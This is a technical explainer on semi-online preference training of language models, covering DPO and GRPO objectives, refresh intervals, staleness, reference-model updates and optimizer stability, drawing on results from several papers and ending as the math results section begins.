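# Semi-online preference optimization: training language models between the offline and fully online extremes

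## What lies between offline and fully online preference training?

Semi-online preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which responses are better, using responses that a recent copy of the same model wrote. It falls between two older methods, offline and fully online training. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected before training starts. In fully online training, the model writes new responses before every parameter update. Semi-online training refreshes the responses at longer intervals, such as every ten or every hundred updates. All three are forms of post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions or solves problems.

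### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. A *rollout* is a response that a model samples for use in training.

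Training also needs a judgment of each rollout. For a math problem with a known answer, a program can give a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it does not. Because 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dedicated checking tool instead of comparing strings.

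No such rule exists for a poem or a piece of advice, so developers use preferences instead. A labeler reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, which produces a *preference pair* of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often use the labelers' choices to train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x, y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%.

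Once a reward model exists, it can label new responses without further human work. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several responses per prompt, scored them with the open reward model Athene-RM-8B, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. For math, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one, and skipped prompts where the responses were all correct or all incorrect.

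The *behavior policy* is the copy of the model that generated the rollouts now in use. The data are *on-policy* if that copy is identical to the current policy and *off-policy* if it differs. The *staleness* of a rollout is the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated it and the current one. "Online" and "on-policy" are easily confused. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines training as online if intermediate versions of the model supply the data, and as on-policy only if the current version always does. Semi-online training is therefore online but mostly off-policy, because only the first update after each refresh uses responses from the exact model that it changes.

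### The DPO loss and whose samples it accepts

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They began with the objective that earlier methods pursued by reinforcement learning: get a high reward without drifting far from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. In symbols, the policy should maximize the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between policy and reference, where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. This problem has an exact solution:

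$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward responses with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But we can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model in it:

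$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. The quantity $h_\theta$ is positive if a response has become more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less likely. The factor $\beta$ controls how far the policy can drift from the reference, with a larger $\beta$ allowing less drift. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Each pair's effect on the parameters is scaled by a weight that shrinks as the policy gets better at ordering the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference are identical, and falls to about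 0.05 when the difference inside the parentheses reaches 3.

This formula does not include the behavior policy. Computing the loss requires only two responses, a ranking of them, and the probability of each under the policy and the reference model. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the responses may come from a person, another model or an earlier checkpoint. The model does not necessarily learn equally well from all of these sources. Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch with the model that generated the data. Lanchantin and colleagues add that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss leads to a higher expected reward.

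### The GRPO objective and why it wants fresh samples

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. It adapts Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs a second large network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares responses with one another. For each prompt the behavior policy, written $\pi_{\text{old}}$, samples a group of $G$ responses, and each response $y_i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an *advantage*:

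$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then maximizes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{J_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Big]$$

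$$J_{i,t} = \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}]$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and over groups of responses that $\pi_{\text{old}}$ sampled. The sums run over the responses in a group and the tokens in each response, and $J_{i,t}$ is the contribution of a single token. $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The last term of $J_{i,t}$ penalizes distance from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The new element is the *importance ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$, which makes a token count double if it has become twice as likely since the behavior policy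 sampled it. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token in a good response has already risen to a ratio of 1.5, the minimum is the constant $1.2\,\hat{A}_i$, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens to a token in a bad response once its ratio drops below 0.8. Clipping does not apply when the ratio moves the other way, so a token in a bad response whose ratio has climbed to 3 contributes $3\hat{A}_i$, three times its normal weight. With fresh rollouts every ratio equals 1, and neither effect occurs. As rollouts age, more tokens contribute no gradient or carry inflated weights, so the objective is reliable only while the two policies stay close.

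Training GRPO on old samples also raises a theoretical concern. PPO's correction for old samples is provably unbiased, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof requires an advantage for each token. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response, so the proof does not apply. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore ran GRPO only on-policy and varied the refresh interval for DPO alone. This was a precaution, since GRPO can run on older samples. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained it that way in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* to find out when training breaks down.

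### One dial from offline to online

The *synchronization interval*, $s$, is the number of updates to the policy between refreshes of the behavior policy. Training is fully online at $s = 1$, semi-online at any larger finite value, and offline at $s = \infty$, where the behavior policy never changes. *Iterative DPO* is semi-online training with a few long rounds. In each round, the policy usually trains on the whole set of prompts before generating new responses.

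The number of updates in such a round depends on the dataset. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, with 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, a full pass takes about 32 updates. Their math set, with more than 250,000 problems and 64 per update, would need about 4,000. An interval of 100 updates therefore covers three full passes through the chat prompts but a fortieth of a pass through the math problems, so the border between "iterative" and "semi-online" is a convention about round length.

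Staleness rises by one with each update between refreshes, from 0 to $s-1$, then returns to 0 at the next refresh. It averages $(s-1)/2$ over a cycle. Those chat runs, which lasted 1,500 updates, can serve as an example.

| $s$ | Regime | Times a model writes responses | Refreshes after the start | Average staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fully online | 1,500 | 1,499 | 0 |
| 10 | semi-online | 150 | 149 | 4.5 updates |
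| 100 | semi-online | 15 | 14 | 49.5 updates |
| ∞ | offline | 1 | 0 | 749.5 updates |

The offline row assumes that the starting model wrote the data. The tradeoff between refreshes and staleness varies greatly down the table. Going from $s = 1$ to $s = 10$ removes nine tenths of the refreshes and adds fewer than five updates to the average staleness. Going from $s = 100$ to offline removes only 14 refreshes but adds 700 updates to the average staleness. If refreshing helps at all, it therefore makes sense to do it at least a few times.

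Staleness is the number of updates since the last refresh, but updates differ in size. Song and colleagues explain that the distance between the current policy and the behavior policy is the sum of the steps taken since that refresh, each multiplied by its learning rate, so a hundred small steps may leave the two policies closer together than ten large ones.

### One quantity under several names

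Notation for the interval varies between papers, but in each scheme the program copies the current parameters into the behavior policy, makes a fixed number of updates, and copies again. Song and colleagues call the interval $S$. The pseudocode of *DeepSeekMath* uses $\mu$ for the number of updates on each batch of rollouts. Xu and colleagues instead divide a run of $T$ updates into $F$ phases, in each of which the behavior policy writes new responses and a labeler annotates them, so the interval is $T/F$. The interval is the whole run when $F = 1$, which is offline training, and a single update when $F = T$.

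| Symbol | Source | What it counts | Fully online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Lanchantin and colleagues | updates between synchronizations | $s = 1$ | $s = \infty$ |
| $S$ | Song and colleagues | updates between synchronizations | $S = 1$ | $S \ge T$ |
| $\mu$ | *DeepSeekMath* | updates on each sampled batch | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu \ge T$ |
| $T/F$ | Xu and colleagues | updates between annotation phases | $F = T$ | $F = 1$ |

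The numbers measure staleness in the same way, but methods with the same number can differ in how often they reuse data. *DeepSeekMath* makes $\mu$ updates on the same batch of rollouts, while the algorithm in *BPO* uses each pair once and discards it. In practice, the *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch, so it was fully online.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compare offline, periodic and online training of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. In the periodic version, which is closely related to semi-online training, they train a new reward model and a new policy after every $\tau$ batches of labeled comparisons, with $\tau = 400$ in their experiments. Each time, they start again from the original starting points and train on all the data so far. The period $\tau$ is therefore similar to $s$ but not equivalent, because $s$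 assumes one policy that keeps training through every refresh.

### Samples, labels and the reference model

Training can refresh the samples, the source of the preference labels, and the reference model on separate schedules. The full algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* does this with three nested loops. The innermost loop makes $\mu$ updates on one batch. The middle loop repeats this $M$ times, sampling new responses each time. The outer loop then copies the current policy into the reference model and trains the reward model further, on new samples mixed with 10% of older data. So the samples change every $\mu$ updates, and the reference model changes every $M \times \mu$.

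Unlike a rule that checks math answers, a reward model that labels responses can go out of date, because it was trained on an earlier model's responses and may score the current model's responses badly. Lanchantin and colleagues kept their reward model fixed throughout and used it to score new rollouts. Asghari and colleagues updated the samples, labels and reward model in their periodic and online runs.

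Offline and online training runs may differ in their reference models as well as in the age of their samples, which complicates comparisons between them. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided this problem in their chat experiments by keeping the reference model fixed at every interval. In their math experiments, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model and the offline run did not, so the gap reflects both the fresher samples and the updated reference model. *BPO* uses the behavior policy as the reference model, so the reference model changes whenever the policy generating the samples does.

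### From weekly labeling to iterative DPO

Periodic refreshing predates DPO and was first applied to the human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compared a reward model trained on human judgments of the policy's output, collected as the policy improved, with one trained only on judgments of the original model's output. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with the first reward model 71% of the time. For continuing a text in a certain style, the simpler offline collection worked about as well.

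A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, moved to large batches. They repeatedly sent many comparisons to labelers and retrained on everything collected so far, and they called this "offline". Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did something quite similar at Anthropic, giving crowdworkers new models roughly every week, but called it "iterated online" training. They acknowledged that this usage was unusual, since they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one. They also tested whether the fresh data helped by training a 52-billion-parameter model twice, with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One run used about 44,000 comparisons from early models, and the other used an even mixture that included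 comparisons from the later, online models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

Meta also collected human judgments in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023) and trained five successive versions of its chat model. According to the paper, Meta chose this schedule because the chat model's responses change as it improves, and a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it has not seen the new kind of response. Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the model by sampling many answers per prompt and fine-tuning on the best one. All the answers in a round came from the model as it stood at the start of that round, so both the samples and the labels followed a semi-online schedule. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming verse. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier rounds.

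DPO, published in May 2023, removed the need to sample from the model during training, and so to refresh the preference data. Researchers soon began refreshing it again. In December 2023 Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended DPO to Iterative DPO and found that repeated rounds were important for the results of their own, related loss. The same month, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalized the weekly practice of Anthropic and Meta as learning in batches. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justified large batches on the grounds that updating a language model after every comparison would take a lot of compute. As late as May 2024, *RLHF Workflow* (2024) described the online iterative form of DPO as largely under-explored compared with the offline form.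 Industry had adopted it by that summer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds of post-training, each with new preference annotations, in which DPO used only the latest batches and the reward model used all of them.

In the studies that ran both, online training usually beat offline DPO. *BPO* reports that, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and equal amounts of preference data, on-policy DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in 77.2% of comparisons, while offline DPO's did so in 72.0%. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that online training did better than offline DPO with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on both math and chat.

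## How does a semi-online DPO run work?

A semi-online DPO run keeps at least two copies of a language model. The *trainer* holds the policy and changes its weights, and the *generator* holds the behavior policy and writes responses. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The program copies the policy's weights into the generator.
2. The generator writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
3. A reward model or an answer checker scores the responses.
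4. The program uses the scores to form a preference pair for each prompt.
5. The trainer computes the DPO loss on these pairs and updates the policy.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat with new prompts until the policy has made $s$ updates. Then the cycle starts again at step 1.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the trainer on 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs and the generator on 8 others, and copied the weights directly from the trainer's GPUs to the generator's at each refresh. The generator sampled at temperature 1, so it drew tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities. With 64 math problems per update and $s = 10$, each frozen copy of the model answers 640 problems before the next refresh. The policy trains on each resulting pair once, when the copy that generated it is 0 to 9 updates behind the policy.

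Other recipes generate a large block of pairs first and then train on it. *Property-Driven Protein Inverse Folding with Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape. In each round, the current model writes sequences and separate programs score them on predicted properties such as solubility. The model then trains on the resulting pairs for several updates, so the predictors do not have to run during training.

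A third design carries pairs over from one cycle to the next. Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on a buffer of pairs, adding new pairs at each refresh and removing old ones, for example by dropping the oldest first. The interval between refreshes then no longer limits staleness. If the buffer holds three rounds of pairs and each round lasts 100 updates, the oldest pairs reach a staleness of 299.

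### From scores to pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best-against-worst rule for chat because it is simple and stable. For math, they draw one pair at random, which leaves many pairs unused. If three of eight responses are correct, for example, there are 15 possible pairs and the policy trains on one. They also tried averaging the loss over all possible pairs, but this made no substantial difference.

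A math problem yields no preference pair when the generator's responses are all correct or all wrong. If the generator solves the problem with probability $p$ and writes $K$ independent responses, this happens with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With eight responses, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 95% or 5% of the time. In the runs that mixed math with chat, roughly half the math problems dropped out of each batch. The effective batch is therefore much smaller than the nominal one and consists mostly of problems of medium difficulty.

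As the model improves, different problems become moderately difficult for it, so a refresh changes the set of usable prompts as well as the responses. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) tracked this over five rounds of training on 7,500 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 37% to 47%, 53% and 56%, then stayed there. The remaining problems were too hard for the model to answer correctly in any of its eight samples.

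Graded scores also allow pairings other than best against worst. Hou and colleagues ranked the candidates and paired each one in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. With eight candidates, the first is paired with the fifth, the second with the sixth, and so on. They kept a pair only if the two scores differed by more than a threshold, which removes comparisons that the predictor could easily have gotten wrong. Qian and colleagues gave the choice to a stronger "teacher" model, which judged the reasoning as well as the final answer.

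### How a pair ages

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how fast a pair loses its weight in training. For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derived it as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

$$\Delta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The term in brackets is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The quantity $\Delta$ is how much the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown relative to the reference model. We call $\beta\Delta$ the *margin*, and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the weight of the pair.

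In this example, $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy starts out equal to the reference. For a fresh pair, both models give the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, so the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. Because the two models give the same values, $\Delta$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. After some updates, the policy gives the chosen response −105 and the rejected one −125. The chosen response has gained 15 and the rejected one has lost 15, so $\Delta = 30$ and the weight falls to $\sigma(-3)$, or about 0.05, which is about a tenth of its original value.

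A gap of 30 can come from small changes to each token, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses are 300 tokens long, the gap reaches 30 when each token of the chosen response becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely. Together, these changes multiply the ratio of the two probabilities by about ten trillion.

| Growth in the gap, $\Delta$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.01$ |
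|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 300 | practically 0 | 0.05 |

How quickly a pair moves down this table depends on $\beta$. Lanchantin and colleagues used 0.01 in their chat runs, so the gap has to grow by 300 before the weight falls to 0.05. They used 0.1 in their math runs.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane measured this growth directly in an 8-billion-parameter model at $\beta = 0.1$. In a run on only 20 pairs, the average gap grew from 0 to 11 in 50 steps, which gives a weight of about 0.25, and to 156 in 300 steps, which gives a weight of less than one in a million. The run trained on the same pairs repeatedly, so the gap probably grew faster than it would if the policy trained on each pair once. Even when each pair is used once, its gap can widen before the trainer reaches it, because all pairs share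 the same network and an update on one math problem also shifts the probabilities of responses to similar problems. A pair used at the end of a long interval may therefore already have a wide gap.

A pair's weight fades as the policy learns it, so reusing old pairs in moderation is fairly harmless. But old pairs also provide less and less to learn from, and those that keep a high weight are a biased selection, the ones the policy still orders wrongly. Some of them are hard, and others are mislabeled. If a labeler swapped the two responses and the policy still favors the better one, with a gap of −30, the pair has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times that of a correctly learned pair with a gap of +30.

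A low weight also doesn't mean that the policy now writes good responses. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities in the example had gone to −125 and −145, the gap would again have grown by 30, although the chosen response would have become less likely than it was at the start. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be worse than either of these. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that the probabilities of both responses usually fall in offline DPO. New samples from the policy can show where that probability went, which can't be learned from the old pairs.

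One common remedy is to add a second term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this in their online and semi-online math runs and saw no benefit. Their explanation is that the chosen responses did not become substantially less likely in those runs.

### Where fresh pairs start

Refreshing the samples replaces the old pairs, but it does not by itself reset their weights to 0.5. That depends on the reference model.

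If the program copies the policy into the reference whenever it copies it into the generator, the policy and reference assign the same probability to every response at each refresh. All new pairs therefore start at $\Delta = 0$ with a weight of 0.5, and these values change as the policy trains until the next refresh. With a fixed reference, a new pair's starting $\Delta$ depends on how much the policy has changed since training began. Suppose the policy has raised the log-probability of the better response by 20 since then and that of the worse one by 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the new pair starts with a weight of 0.18. If the two increases are swapped, the weight is 0.82. A fixed reference thus gives more weight to new pairs for which training has so far favored the worse response.

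It also holds the policy near its starting point, and a moving reference gives that up. The best policy for a given reference is the reference tilted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the derivation of DPO shows. If the result then becomes the new reference, the next round tilts it again, and after $n$ complete rounds the policy is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If each round reached its optimum, five such rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the same model as a single round at $\beta = 0.02$. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but updating the reference still lets the model move further from the original, much as a smaller $\beta$ would.

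The effect is strongest at $s = 1$. If the program updates the reference before every step, $\Delta$ is 0 for every pair when it is used, so every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. The gradient then only raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. The loss no longer restrains the policy more strongly as it moves away from where it began.

A moving reference can also preserve mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how this happens in iterative DPO, where the policy from one round normally becomes the reference for the next. If noisy preferences distort the policy in one round, the next round measures changes relative to that distorted policy, and the error can grow from round to round.

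### Tying the reference to the behavior policy

Xu and colleagues nevertheless argued in *BPO* for using the behavior policy, the model that wrote the samples, as the reference. They reasoned that the policy being trained should stay close to that model because the labels are informative only about the kind of response it writes. The DPO loss is otherwise unchanged, and one copy of the weights serves as both the behavior policy and the reference.

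The test with fresh samples at every step is the cleanest, because only the reference differs between the two versions. On the Reddit summaries, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached a win rate of 89.5% with BPO, against 77.2% for DPO with a fixed reference. That 12-point gap is more than twice the 5 points that fresh samples had added to offline DPO in the same setting. The gains were smaller on two dialogue tasks that DPO with a fixed reference already handled well, with win rates of 93.5% against 90.6% for helpfulness and 97.7% against 96.9% for harmlessness. Two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC, also improved on all three tasks with the moving reference.

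The behavior policy is a better model than the original, but that alone does not explain why it makes a better reference for DPO. Xu and colleagues trained a model with BPO to convergence, until its summaries won 91.5% of comparisons, and then used it as the fixed reference for a new DPO run. That run still did clearly worse than BPO on both summaries and helpfulness, so a strong reference does not give the same benefit as one that stays close to the policy being trained. This fits the arithmetic above, since the margins of a policy that starts far from its reference reflect the distance between the two models as much as what the policy has learned.

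In these experiments, the same reward model labeled the training pairs and judged the final win rates, so part of the gain may come from exploiting that model's quirks. Every run also used $\beta = 0.1$. A moving reference loosens the constraint on the policy, so a fixed reference with a smaller $\beta$ might have closed some of the gap, but *BPO* does not include that comparison.

The method was also unstable in its simplest form. Xu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. With a single adapter and a reference that moved at every step, quality deteriorated early in training. They got stable runs by training an ensemble of five adapters and merging them into one for use. They gave the same ensemble to the competing methods, which also benefited, so the ensemble does not explain BPO's lead. They also tried using a slowly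 moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. With a single adapter, either training broke down within about 40 updates or the reference moved so slowly that it behaved like a fixed one.

### Updating the reference without fresh samples

If a moving reference helps because it resets the margins, it should help even on offline data. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on offline preference datasets. They argue that the loss curve flattens as margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse a fall in the policy's probability on good responses, and that copying the policy into the reference restores the slope. They tried copying at intervals from 32 to 1,024 steps with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and an interval of 512 gave significant improvements on both dialogue and summaries. With Llama 3 8B, moving the reference raised DPO's win rate on general chat benchmarks by up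 to 9.5 points.

Two papers from 2026 give a range of intervals. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with DPO and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the correct answer in a pair than to the incorrect one. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* compares a new loss, GGPO, with GRPO and reports math accuracy for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on off-policy samples.

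| Training | Measure | Fixed reference | Reference updated periodically |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B model | correct ordering of pairs | 50% | 68% (every 2,000 steps), 71% (every 1,000 or 500), 73% (every 200) |
| GGPO, 1.7B model | math accuracy | 33.0% | 45.0% (every 320 updates), 46.6% (every 160) |
| GRPO, 1.7B model | math accuracy | 42.6% | 42.5% (every 320 updates), 42.4% (every 160) |

In the DPO runs, even the least frequent updates brought most of the gain, though ordering pairs correctly is easier than writing correct answers. The GRPO row is a reason for caution in generalizing from this result. GRPO weights each response by its advantage rather than by a margin against the reference model, so it has no weight that shrinks as the margin grows and that an update could restore.

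Updating the reference more often is not always better. *Humanline* (2025) combines reference updates with a limit on how far any token's probability can move from the reference, and applies both to DPO, GRPO and a related loss. In chat training with Llama 3 8B, offline training with both changes matched online training, and the reference updates accounted for most of the improvement. Updating every step and updating every fourth step worked equally well. In math training with GRPO and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, updating every step made the reward collapse, while any interval from 12 to 24 steps avoided the collapse and matched online training.

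The timing of the copy also matters. In *Humanline*, the program copies the weights after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so the reference is always at least one update behind. Copying after the update, which makes the two models identical, gave worse results. Users of the method also have to adjust the learning rate or the limit on gradient size by a factor of 0.1 to 4.

### Length collapse with a fixed reference

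Semi-online training does not always require a moving reference. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, it beat offline DPO even with a fixed one. Math training, however, needed a moving reference to succeed. When they turned off the reference updates in online DPO, the model's answers became extremely short, and the reward on held-out problems fell too. Faster training also raised the risk of this collapse. The collapse is surprising at first, because a fixed reference is supposed to prevent this sort of drift.

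The lengths of the training responses offer a partial explanation. At the start of training, the model's answers fell into two clusters, one very short and one very long, and the short ones were more often correct. A random correct answer was therefore likely to be shorter than a random incorrect one, so DPO pushed the policy toward shorter answers as well as correct ones. In a stable run, the policy got past this stage and its answers gradually became longer, but in the collapsed run they kept shrinking until they were too short for the policy to reason its way to an answer. Lanchantin and colleagues present the two clusters as a hypothesis, and it does not explain why updating the reference helps. Gorbatovski and colleagues' account, in which a flattened loss makes a bad trend hard to reverse, would fit, but they developed it for offline data.

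However, training on math can still work with a fixed reference. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained a model online on math and chat prompts together, with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.01$. The model solved 57.3% of the problems in the Math500 benchmark, close to the 58.7% from the online run that trained only on math and updated its reference. The chat prompts may have kept the answers from shrinking, or the smaller $\beta$ may have done so by keeping the weights of the pairs from fading. Because the run changed several settings at once, we can't separate these causes.

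| Setting | Math | Chat | Math and chat together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | updated with the generator | fixed | fixed |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 | 32 |

The table also helps reconcile these results with *BPO*. The chat runs that did well with a fixed reference used a $\beta$ ten times smaller than the one in *BPO*. This let the policy move much further from the reference and kept the weight on fresh pairs near 0.5. It suggests that a run needs either updates to the reference or a small $\beta$, but this remains a conjecture because neither paper varied $\beta$ and the reference schedule together.

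### Keeping the updates stable

Even with a suitable reference, Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly. The most useful remedy they found was a small constant in Adam, the standard algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. For each weight, Adam computes

$$\text{change} = -\,\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of recent gradients, and $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares. The division makes the size of the change nearly independent of the size of the gradient. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

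Suppose the gradient for some parameter is steady at one millionth. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam changes the parameter by 99% of the learning rate, nearly as much as it would for a gradient ten thousand times larger. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the change is only 1% of the learning rate, while the larger gradient still gets nearly its full effect. In DPO, gradients shrink as pairs age. When most pairs in a batch have weights near zero, the remaining gradient is largely noise, and a tiny $\epsilon$ lets Adam magnify that noise into full-sized steps. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest much the same reason for the improvement they saw with a larger $\epsilon$.

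Gradient clipping prevents one unusual batch from changing the policy too much. If the length of the whole gradient vector exceeds a threshold, the trainer scales the vector down to that length. The math runs used a large $\epsilon$ with a loose threshold of 1.0, while the chat runs used the usual $\epsilon$ with a strict threshold of 0.1. A larger $\epsilon$ also slows learning, but Lanchantin and colleagues say that raising the learning rate or adjusting the clipping can offset this.

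## How much of the online gain does semi-online DPO recover?

Once they had a stable recipe, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model at several synchronization intervals and compared the results. A convenient summary of such a comparison is the *recovered share*, the part of the online gain that semi-online training achieves:

$$R = \frac{\text{semi-online score} - \text{offline score}}{\text{online score} - \text{offline score}}$$

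If offline training scores 50, online training 60 and semi-online training 58, semi-online training recovers 80% of the online gain. A share above 100% means that semi-online training beat online training. The online gain is the denominator, so the share is very sensitive to errors in the scores when that gain is small. An error of 2 points in the semi-online score shifts the share by about 7 percentage points if online training adds 30 points, but by 50 percentage points if it adds only 4.

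### The math results

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The math problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection of competition problems with answers. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, which an answer checker can't grade; multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess; and synthetic problems, whose reference answers may be wrong. They set aside 1,980 of the remaining 261,440 problems for validation and another 1,980 for testing.

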